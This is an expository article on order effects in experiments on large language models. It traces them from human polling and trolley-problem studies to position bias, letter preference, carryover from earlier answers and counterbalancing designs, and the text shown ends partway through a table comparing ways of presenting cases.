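# Order effects in experiments on large language models, and how to order the cases

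## What order effects are and how human studies deal with them

An order effect is a change in answers caused only by the sequence in which the material appears. Pollsters and psychologists have studied such effects in people for decades. Researchers now face the same problem when they give large language models survey questions, moral dilemmas and other short cases, and draw conclusions from averages over many answers. They take most of their vocabulary and nearly all of their remedies from the human studies.

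A poll about two politicians shows the effect at its plainest. On 6 and 7 September 1997 Gallup asked half of a sample of 1,002 people whether they generally thought that Bill Clinton, then the US president, was honest and trustworthy, and then put the same question about the vice president, Al Gore. The other half heard the question about Gore first. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, give the shares who said yes:

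| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

More people trusted Clinton when they were asked about him after Gore, and fewer trusted Gore when they were asked about him after Clinton. Gore led by 18 points when the two halves of the sample were compared on the first question each heard, before the other man had been mentioned, but by only 3 points when they were compared on the second. Within each half, Gore led by 10 points among people asked about Clinton first and by 11 among those asked about Gore first. A pollster who wants to know how much more the public trusted Gore therefore has to decide whether the question is about each man on his own or about the two side by side, and more interviews would not settle that.

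The order changed the totals but hardly changed the share of people who trusted only one of the two men. Kang (2026) notes in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that this share was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Earlier researchers had found the same near-equality across 72 datasets, most from national surveys.

### Case order, option order and the order of evidence

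The Clinton and Gore poll varied the *case order*: the sequence in which several separate cases (vignettes, questions or items) reach the same respondent.

*Option order* is the sequence of the answer choices, or of the candidates being compared, within one case. As a precaution against order effects, when Gallup asked people to describe their political views, it read the categories from "very conservative" to "very liberal" to half the sample and in reverse to the other half, according to Mystery Pollster's *Ideology as a Diagnostic, Part III*. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments in Gallup's telephone surveys, all on questions with two possible answers. Where the order mattered, people mostly leaned towards the answer they heard last, and more so when the question was hard to follow.

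The *order of evidence* is the sequence of the facts within one case. A vignette about a risky policy, for example, might list the people it harms before or after the people it saves. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reviews experiments on legal judgment and reports that later evidence has usually weighed more, though some researchers have found the opposite. Evidence also persuades people more when it follows the order of events than when it comes in random order. This is a reason to treat the order of evidence separately from other kinds of order. Asking about Al Gore second did not change how honest he was, but shuffling the facts of a story can make it harder to understand, so a change of verdict need not be a mistake.

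### Moral and legal cases

Much of the evidence on case order in moral judgment comes from the trolley problem. In the standard dilemma, Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of the diversion and disapprove of the push, although each kills one person to save five. People approve of the diversion less often if they have just judged the push.

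Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that judging Push first affected opinions of Switch, but not much the other way round. They then designed an experiment to bring out this pattern. Fifty people at the University of Göttingen judged five dilemmas in which a train threatened three workers and saving them would kill one stranger. The dilemmas ran from Push to the standard switch case through three intermediate cases, each only slightly different from its neighbours. Half of the participants judged them in that order and half in reverse. On a scale from 1 (the rescuer should not act at all) to 6 (the rescuer absolutely should), the switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders.

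In one group, 17 of 25 people approved of the diversion, while in the other 17 of 25 disapproved. The middle dilemma came third in both orderings, yet its average was 2.52 when the series began with Push and 3.84 in the other ordering. Position cannot explain that difference, which leaves carryover, the influence of an earlier case, or of the answer to it, on a later answer.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that professional philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of other people, and that the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether reflection would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with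 graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but their order effect was no smaller. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem well or who said they had held a stable opinion on it beforehand. Overall, people gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second.

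In a sample of that size, order affected both cases, but it affected Switch more. On a seven-point scale of moral badness, Switch was rated 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push was rated 5.5 when first and 5.2 when second. An experiment with 25 people per ordering would most likely miss a shift as small as the one for Push. In 2012 the order of the cases had also affected how many philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 data showed no detectable difference, with 59% endorsing the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second.

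The order effect also depends on the content of the cases. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, replicated the one-sided pattern with 162 people and then replaced the victims with teacups. Participants now judged whether to break one cup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing a cup at a toy truck. This time the effect ran both ways. Participants found the diversion less acceptable after judging the throw, and the throw more acceptable after judging the diversion. When another group judged whether the same two acts broke a household rule, the order made no detectable difference. Researchers who change the details of a familiar dilemma therefore cannot assume that its order effect will stay the same.

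Judgments of legal cases can even shift in the opposite direction. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all laypeople. Three of the studies varied what people had judged beforehand. In one, 199 people ruled on whether a patient who wanted to die could lawfully do so in hospital, so that his organs could go to others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 61 of the 98 people who saw his case first granted the application, compared with 39 of the 101 who had just ruled on a patient with depression. Approval in the depression case was low in both orders and changed much less. This study's results still follow the trolley pattern.

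In one experiment, people judged two criminal cases in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten one of their crew. In the milder case, the captain had lost a fair draw of lots; in the harsher one, the two senior men killed the apprentice in his sleep. Judging the milder case first made the harsher one look worse. People who judged the apprentice case first rated the reasonableness of the sailors' defence at 51.5 out of 100, while those who had just judged the lottery case rated it at 36.2. When the researchers asked people whether the earlier case had influenced them, 61% said that it had not. A further study with 300 people repeated the result. When people saw the apprentice case alone, 72 of 102 convicted, compared with 90 of 98 who saw it after the lottery case.

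Psychologists have several explanations for these effects. People may want to look consistent, so they repeat a verdict when the next case resembles the last. An earlier case may make them notice a consideration they would otherwise have overlooked. A disturbing case may leave an emotion that affects the next judgment. On the causal-model account, Push draws attention to the path from the act to the death, which people can also find in Switch, whereas the path from the act to the rescue in Switch has no separate counterpart in Push. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel a need to justify a prohibition, and that the justification ("you must not kill an innocent person") stays in mind for later cases.

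None of these explanations fits all the results. A wish for consistency cannot explain why people judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after the lottery case, and lingering emotion is unlikely to cause order effects in judgments about teacups. The overlooked-consideration account fits the lifeboat cases best, but convictions barely changed when a prosecutor's speech simply pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots (75 of 100, against 72 of 102 without the speech). Researchers cannot yet use theory to predict reliably which cases will affect judgments of which others, so a sensible design guards against influence in any direction.

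### Counterbalancing

Because one case or condition has to come first, researchers use several orderings so that none gains from its position. This is called counterbalancing. Researchers assign participants to the orderings at random, just as they assign patients to treatments, because otherwise the people who get one ordering may differ from the people who get another.

The easiest method is to have software shuffle the cases separately for each participant. In a large sample, every case then appears in every position about equally often, but in a small sample the balance is only rough. With more than a handful of cases, hardly any two participants see the same order, so researchers can't compare one order with another directly.

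A researcher can instead use every possible ordering. Two cases have two orderings, and most of the experiments on moral and legal pairs used both. In general, *n* cases have *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orderings, because any of the *n* can come first, any of the remaining *n* − 1 can come second, and so on. Three cases have 6 orderings (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), six have 720, and ten have 3,628,800. If a thousand participants each saw one ordering of ten cases, the experiment would cover fewer than one in 3,600 of the possible orderings.

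A Latin square gets by with far fewer. It is a set of orderings in which every case takes every position equally often, and for four cases four orderings are enough:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Ordering 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Ordering 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Ordering 4 | D | A | B | C |

This square is a rotation, meaning each ordering moves the first case of the previous one to the end. Each case appears equally often in every position, but some cases follow each other more often than others. B comes directly after A in three of the four orderings, so if A were Push and B were Switch, three quarters of the participants would judge Switch right after Push. A Williams square avoids this because every case also directly follows every other case equally often.

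Many studies use a few fixed orderings and assign a group of participants to each, as Gallup did with Clinton and Gore and Wiegmann and colleagues did with their five dilemmas. Because many people see each ordering, researchers can compare the group averages to check whether order mattered. But two orderings of five dilemmas are a small fraction of those possible. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, the switch case came either first or last, and never directly after Push, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from Push itself and how much from the gradual series in between.

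Counterbalancing spreads an order effect evenly over the cases, but leaves it in the averages. The Göttingen switch case averages 3.38 over both orderings, slightly on the disapproving side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. Yet people who met that case first gave it 4.08, and a separate group of 20 students who judged nothing else gave it 4.45. When the influence runs mainly in one direction, the average of two orders describes how people judge the case alongside others, which may be quite far from how they judge it alone. To find out how people judge each case alone, the researchers had to give each student a single dilemma, so they needed 100 students to collect 20 judgments of each.

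### Runs, temperature and a subject that forgets

In an experiment on a language model, the closest equivalent of a participant is a run. A run is a new conversation that starts with the researcher's prompt and ends when the model has given its answers. To simulate 200 participants, a researcher starts 200 runs. Runs that receive the same ordering form a response group, which corresponds to one half of Gallup's sample.

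Runs with identical prompts can still end differently, because chance enters into the output. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, then at temperature *T* its probability is

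$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 80% and "no" with 20% at *T* = 1, the split becomes 94 to 6 at *T* = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches 0, the model gives the top-scoring answer every time. A hundred runs of the same prompt then give no more information than a single run, except that small numerical differences in the computing hardware occasionally change the answer when the top scores are nearly tied.

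Variation between runs of a model therefore differs from variation between people. Gallup's 1,002 telephone respondents each had a different life history, while 1,002 runs are draws from one model. Researchers can also skip the draws and read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, treating them as the shares of a surveyed population. Kang tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and found probabilities close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, 7 of 8 pairs were still nearly deterministic. A thousand runs of such a model at ordinary temperatures would be almost unanimous, but it would be wrong to read this as agreement among a thousand people.

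Models are convenient subjects because nothing carries over from one run to the next, provided that the researcher opens a new conversation each time and switches off any memory feature. A philosopher who has judged Push and then Switch will remember them, and cannot come back the next day and judge them in the opposite order as if for the first time. So Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to compare different people, and for the 2015 experiment they left out every department they had contacted for the earlier one.

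By contrast, a researcher can give the same model all 720 orderings of six cases, several times each if the budget allows, and can also collect its judgment of each case in isolation. The researcher can copy a conversation after the third case, which is impossible with a human participant, and continue the copies with different fourth cases, so that everything before the fourth case is identical. The researcher can also change an earlier answer in a copy, which helps separate the effect of reading a case from the effect of judging it.

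A new conversation does not undo the model's training, and a model trained on thousands of texts about the trolley problem is no more naive about it than the philosophers were. The model also keeps access to earlier cases within a conversation. When it judges the fourth case, its input includes the first three cases and its own answers to them.

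## Why the order changes a model's answer

Putting the same cases in another order changes the model's input. The network combines the words differently, a preference for certain letters or positions benefits different options, and in a conversation each question may follow different earlier answers. These changes may not alter the answer if the model strongly favours one option, but even a small effect can alter it when two options are close.

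### Causal attention and position encoding

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention lets one token's vector take in information from others. The network computes a score $z_{ij}$ for the relevance of token *j* to token *i*, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted average of the vectors to that of token *i*. In the usual design, causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the weight of token *j* is

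$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{z_{ik}}} \quad \text{if } j \le i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The causal mask is the rule that sets the other weights to 0. If a prompt describes Push and then Switch, the vectors for Switch can contain information about Push, but the vectors for Push contain nothing about Switch. Swapping the cases reverses this. The vectors for a question at the end of the prompt can contain information about both cases, but the network has still processed only the second case using information about the first.

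The network also receives explicit position information. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors used to compute the relevance scores by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the scores depend on the distance between tokens. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) attributes the dependence on order to the causal mask and the position encoding alone. The transformer's other components compute the same result wherever a passage appears.

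Causal attention on its own favours early text, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. An early token influences the end of the prompt directly and also through every token in between. Take three tokens, and assume that each gives equal weight to itself and to everything before it. The third token's vector is then made up as follows:

| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
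|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| After two layers, if each layer keeps half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

After one layer, half of the second token's vector comes from the first token. In the second layer, the third token therefore takes in the first token both directly and through the second. With enough layers of attention alone, nearly everything would come from the first token. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens reduce this effect.

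Trained models do not end up in that state. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the residual connection. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, which preserves information about recent tokens. The last row of the table shows a crude version of this, in which the middle token contributes least. If every layer kept half of the old vector, the first token would still dominate after dozens of layers, so the researchers measured how much each layer keeps in ten models. They then predicted how strongly each position influences the next token and compared the predictions with measured influence on three collections of text. On a scale where 0 means identical profiles and 1 the greatest possible difference, the average distance between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62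 for a calculation with attention alone. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle.

The theory accounts for a general bias towards the beginning and end of a prompt. But the measurements concern the next word of ordinary text, averaged over many passages, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for later work. A researcher cannot use these measurements to predict which of two dilemmas will shift the verdict on the other.

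### Set-LLM, a model that ignores the order of the options

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, removed the dependence on order for material that has no natural sequence, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. They changed the two components responsible, in four steps:

1. They removed the ordinary position numbers.
2. They removed the causal mask within the prompt, so that every token there could draw on every other. At this point the network could no longer tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".
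3. They added position numbers that start from the same value for every option. If the question takes up positions 0 to 5, each option begins at 6. The words within an option thus have an order, but the options do not.
4. They added a mask that stops the tokens of one option from drawing on those of another. Without it, the network could not distinguish a prompt that calls Paris great and London awful from one with the adjectives swapped.

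Reordering the options now only reorders their vectors, and Egressy and Stühmer prove that the output stays the same. They also trained intermediate versions of a small model, Gemma 2B, on the task and tested each one. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the second column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering.

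| Version | Average over orderings | Correct in every ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Causal mask, no position numbers | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| Position numbers, no causal mask | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Either component alone makes the answers depend on order. The ordinary model answered more than half of the questions correctly on average, but it got fewer than a quarter right in every order of the options.

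The changes did not reduce accuracy. Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version in 18 of 20 comparisons when accuracy was averaged over orderings, and in all 20 when the answer had to be right in every ordering. However, a model trained with the usual mask and positions needs further training to work without them. This took one to four hours on a single processor for each model and benchmark. Egressy and Stühmer also had to run their models at 32-bit precision, because at lower precision the rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They tested only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

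The method does not solve the problem for most experiments on existing models. Researchers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot change its attention mechanism, and a retrained model is no longer the one whose judgments they set out to study. The method also would not help in a conversation where the model answers each case before the next one arrives, because those answers are given in sequence.

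### Letters and slots

In a multiple-choice question, a model may favour a letter, perhaps because "A" is more common than "D" in its training text, or a position, such as the last one before the answer. The usual layout always puts the same letter in the same position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that swapped the correct answer with the option in each position in turn. Some models avoided option D, but the test could not show whether the letter or the last position was the cause.

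*PageRecall* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a system with the opposite preference. Over 50 questions it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. The developers then asked each question with the option texts in three different arrangements and took a majority vote, which corrected two answers on their development questions. The vote evens out the preference but doesn't show whether the system favored the letter D or the last position, because D stayed last in every arrangement.

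To separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its slot in the list, a researcher has to move the letters independently of the slots, for instance by labelling the first option D. Zheng and colleagues did this in a 2024 study. According to *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, they found that the letter mattered more than the slot. But in the legal questions of *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), the slot mattered more than the letter.

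The legal study also tested whether the content of the options affects a model's answer. It gave models the answer options without the question and put the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If content has no effect, a model picks each slot at a fixed rate, and its accuracy when the correct option is in that slot equals that rate. The four accuracies must therefore add up to 1. For Amazon's Nova Pro they added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 25% expected from guessing. Nova Pro still picked some slots more often than others, so if the study had used a single ordering and the correct answers had happened to be in those slots, the resulting accuracy could have been mistaken for knowledge.

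Which preference is stronger evidently depends on the model and the material. Randomising the order of the option texts spreads both preferences over the options, but it does not stop a model from choosing "A" too often. *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models chose "A" too often even with randomised options. In a survey, where no answer is correct, this combination pulls the results of every question towards an even split. For example, if a model always answers "A", two options in random order are each chosen half of the time, whatever they contain.

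Removing the letters solves only part of the problem. *ABCD* (2026) compares label sets, including some in which every option has the same label, such as a dash or an "X". Labels with little meaning reduced the variation in results. An "X" could introduce a new bias, since people often use it to mark a wrong answer.

Even without letters, a model may prefer an option because of its position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while nearly all neglected D. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. This is only indirect evidence that letters can mask a preference for the first position, because the models were writing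 questions rather than answering them. When a model writes the test questions, though, the correct answers will probably be unevenly spread from the start.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how much such preferences explain. They gave 41 open models the questions from 12 benchmarks, with the options in every rotation. They used 5% of the questions to estimate each model's preference for the letters, then examined which answers to the remaining questions changed with the order. With four options, these unstable answers tended to fall on the letters that the model was estimated to prefer. The median similarity between the estimated preferences and the distribution of unstable answers was 0.87, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Because A always came first, part of this may be a preference for positions rather than letters. When the researchers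 corrected the models' probabilities for the estimated preference, the unstable answers spread more evenly over the letters, but almost as many answers changed with the order as before. The preference therefore affects which letter an unstable answer falls on more than it affects whether the answer is unstable.

### Near-ties and real preferences

A model is more likely to change its answer when its leading options are close in probability. Ok and colleagues compared questions whose answers changed with questions whose answers stayed the same, within each model and benchmark. In a randomly chosen pair with one question of each kind, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two most probable options about 85% of the time. This also held among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, so the pattern isn't just a result of more accurate models changing their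 answers less often. The result is a correlation, and the researchers leave open whether uncertainty causes the changes. We would expect the same pattern if an option's position gave it a small advantage, because that advantage could change the answer only when the other option's lead was small.

If the model has no preference between two options, choosing the first does little harm. It is worse if position makes the model choose an option that it would otherwise rank lower. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, devised a test to tell these situations apart. They present a pair equally often in both orders, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1, and count how often each option wins:

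| Preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | The same position wins in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| None | The same position wins in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

An example from the paper shows how a higher temperature can reveal a preference that the order hides. Suppose that a model values option *a* at 5 and option *b* at 5.1, and that coming first adds 0.2 to an option's value. At temperature 0, *a* wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1), and so does *b* (5.3 against 5). Each option wins half the time, so the model looks indifferent. Suppose that temperature 1 adds random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. Then *a* wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it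 comes first. Over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the comparisons.

Yin and colleagues ran the test on three models released in 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models compared CVs and wall colours for a child's room, each sorted into four levels of quality so that the options in a pair were similar. For the colours, this gave 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 0, position decided at least 98% of the choices in all 12. At temperature 1, the models showed a statistically significant preference between the colours in 8 combinations, with p < 0.000001 in 3 of them. In one pair of CVs, the choice depended on the order at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 one candidate won 1.5 times as often as the other.

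So at least some of these order effects did more than break ties. The word "indifferent" is too strong for the other four colour combinations, because a slight preference would take many more runs to detect. The test also assumes that both options gain equally from the favoured position. If *b* gained more from coming first than *a* did, the model would choose *b* more often overall even if it valued the two equally.

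The direction of the position effect also varied with the options. All three models tended to choose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, though they switched at different quality levels. With three options, two of the models sometimes favoured the middle. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time at the second-lowest quality level. A correction estimated on one set of options may therefore fail on another, even for the same model.

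At temperature 0, just averaging over both orders would have produced a tie for all 12 colour combinations, including the 8 in which the model had a preference.

### The model's own earlier answers

The causes so far can all operate within a single question, but when a model answers several cases in one conversation, its own earlier answers also become part of the input. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 open models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral), with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

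Armstrong took 120 things in four areas: activities, foods, animals and social groups. For each he wrote six yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs for each thing, or 3,600 in total. Each conversation began with a system prompt telling the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, followed by the first question, an answer that Armstrong had inserted in the model's place, and the second question. Each pair appeared once with "Yes" inserted and once with "No". The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

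For the second answer, Armstrong computed the log-odds of "Yes",

$$\ell = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}),$$

and defined the coupling of a pair as the difference that the first answer makes:

$$\kappa = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}},$$

where the subscript shows which first answer he had inserted.

The first answer makes the same second answer more likely if the coupling is positive and less likely if it is negative. With a coupling of 1, changing the first answer from "No" to "Yes" multiplies the odds of a second "Yes" by about 2.7. This would raise its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. In about two thirds of the tests on the 19 models trained to follow instructions, the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone, so even a clear coupling would often leave the answer unchanged. On average, the first answer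 changed the probability of "Yes" by between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-trained models, most couplings were negative, meaning that a yes to one question made a yes to the next less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 19% were positive. Some negative couplings are reasonable, since someone who calls a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But every model got the same pairs of questions, and in Qwen3-0.6B all the couplings were positive, so the content of the questions cannot explain the differences between models. Some model judges accept an item less often after accepting the previous one, which may be a similar effect.

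Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the networks. For each first question, he recorded the model's internal vector at the answer token after "Yes" and after "No", and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction that represents having answered yes rather than no. When two questions had similar directions, the answer to one tended to make the same answer to the other more likely. Across models, the correlation between the similarity of directions and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 on things he had not used to choose where in the network to measure. It remained positive in all 22 models after he allowed for similarity in the questions' wording.

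He also averaged these directions over many questions to get a shared direction for each model. He then removed it across a band of layers by setting each vector's component along it to the average value in ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. One direction in each model therefore accounts for most of the effect, whether the questions are about chess or politicians.

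The effect of this direction on the answer to a later question varies much more. When Armstrong pushed the vectors a fixed distance towards "yes", the second answer moved towards "no" for between 0% and 21% of the questions in three models without instruction training, and for between 14% and 49% in their instruction-trained versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose survey answers Kang had found to be almost deterministic, it did so for 96% of the questions.

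Changing the system prompt alone reversed the effect in that model. 12% of the couplings were positive when the model was told to answer as a survey respondent, compared with 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. None of the other five models that Armstrong tested with both prompts changed nearly as much. Carryover measured under one system prompt may therefore have the opposite sign under another.

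Removing the direction is more useful for explaining the effect than for preventing it, because it requires access to the model's internals and can change answers to questions asked on their own. The gentlest form of removal, which left the first token of the prompt untouched, barely affected how well 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models predicted ordinary text. But after it, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer to only 66% of single questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. The direction apparently also represents some of a model's general tendency to say yes.

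The experiment leaves out part of what happens in an ordinary conversation. Because Armstrong inserted both answers, at least one in each pair was not the model's more likely choice, and a model may react differently to an answer it would rarely give. All the questions were short and had only two answers. Comparing the two versions also excludes the effect of just reading the first question, because both versions included it. In an experiment on moral dilemmas, that effect could be as large as the effect of the answer.

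### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

In 2023 Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the answer options lowered performance by between 13% and 75%, as *GYROval* notes. The models they tested are now outdated.

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge with four options per question. They put every correct answer under A, then repeated the test with B, C and D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four placements, both when it answered directly and when it was asked to think step by step. The numbers after "Qwen3" are billions of parameters.

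| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap for direct answers does not shrink steadily as models get larger, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to position. The smallest model has the widest gap, but Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a wider one than its predecessor. Step-by-step reasoning has a clearer effect. It narrowed the gap in six of the eight models, left it unchanged in GPT-5.2 and widened it in DeepSeek-V3.2.

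Worked examples in the prompt can widen the gap. When Li and colleagues put five solved questions before each new one and asked for direct answers, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B rose to 56.9 points, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose from 1.6 to 10.1. A model with a small gap in English may also have a large one in another language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English but 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages tested.

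Li and colleagues also tested models in "thinking" mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and described such models as almost immune to position bias. They based this on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more even across positions in thinking mode, but DeepSeek-V4 had little room to improve.

The gaps also depend on the task. When the models had to find an answer in one of 20 documents, most did better if that document was near the beginning or the end, which roughly matches the U-shaped profiles. In English, the gaps on this task ranged from 2.1 to 6.8 points. On multiple-choice questions, the models generally did best when the correct answer came first.

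These figures understate how often individual answers change. If a model loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others when the correct option moves from A to B, its accuracy stays the same although 100 results have changed. The figures also come from questions with a correct answer, where reasoning can turn a near-tie between options into a clear preference. A moral dilemma may remain a close call after any amount of reasoning, so a model that is only slightly sensitive to order on MMLU may still be more sensitive to it in moral judgments.

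## Presenting cases separately, in one prompt or in sequence

Before choosing any orderings, a researcher must decide how many cases to put in one conversation. An earlier case can affect a later answer only if it is still in the model's input, so this decision determines which order effects can arise. Researchers use three formats: a fresh run for each case, a single prompt with all the cases, and a conversation that presents the cases one at a time. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can present the same questionnaire in all three.

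### The three formats

With separate runs, each conversation contains the instructions and a single case. Collecting 100 answers to each of ten cases takes 1,000 runs. Each answer shows how the model judges that case on its own, so case order can't affect it.

Even when cases are presented separately, the material inside each case still has an order, including the answer options, the facts of the story and any series of questions about it. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) had models play a guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms taste best. The prompt listed the colours, and it listed the possible scores from lowest to highest or the reverse. Liu and colleagues shuffled both orders because a model might favour whatever came first.

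With one prompt, the researcher lists all the cases under the instructions and asks for a list of answers. The model processes every case before it writes its first answer, and its input for each later answer also includes the earlier answers. Case order therefore matters both when the model processes the cases and when it answers them. Even the first answer may depend on the last case, so this format never yields a judgment of a case in isolation.

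With successive turns, the model answers each case before it receives the next. For each new case, the researcher's software resends the whole conversation with that case added at the end. Each answer shows how the model judges a case after the particular cases and answers that came before it. The first answer is equivalent to one from a separate run, as long as the instructions don't mention that more cases will follow. If every case comes first in some of the runs, the researcher therefore gets isolated judgments of all the cases without having to run them separately.

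When cases are presented in successive turns, swapping them can also change which one directly follows their shared background. Kang asked pairs of questions this way, and for two items added a header that set a historical scene, but only before whichever question came first. Repeating the header before both questions would have avoided this problem.

### Calls and tokens

Suppose the instructions take up *I* tokens, each case *q* and each answer *a*, and there are *n* cases. The formulas in the table give the number of input tokens the model processes for one simulated participant. The last two columns are Kreutner and colleagues' measurements for 16 short survey questions. The times are for Llama-3.3-70B answering three times as each of 7,530 people.

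| Format | Calls | Input tokens | Measured input | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | $n$ | $n(I+q)$ | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| One prompt | 1 | $I+nq$ | 723 | 1 h 35 min |
| Successive turns | $n$ | $n(I+q)+(q+a)\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |

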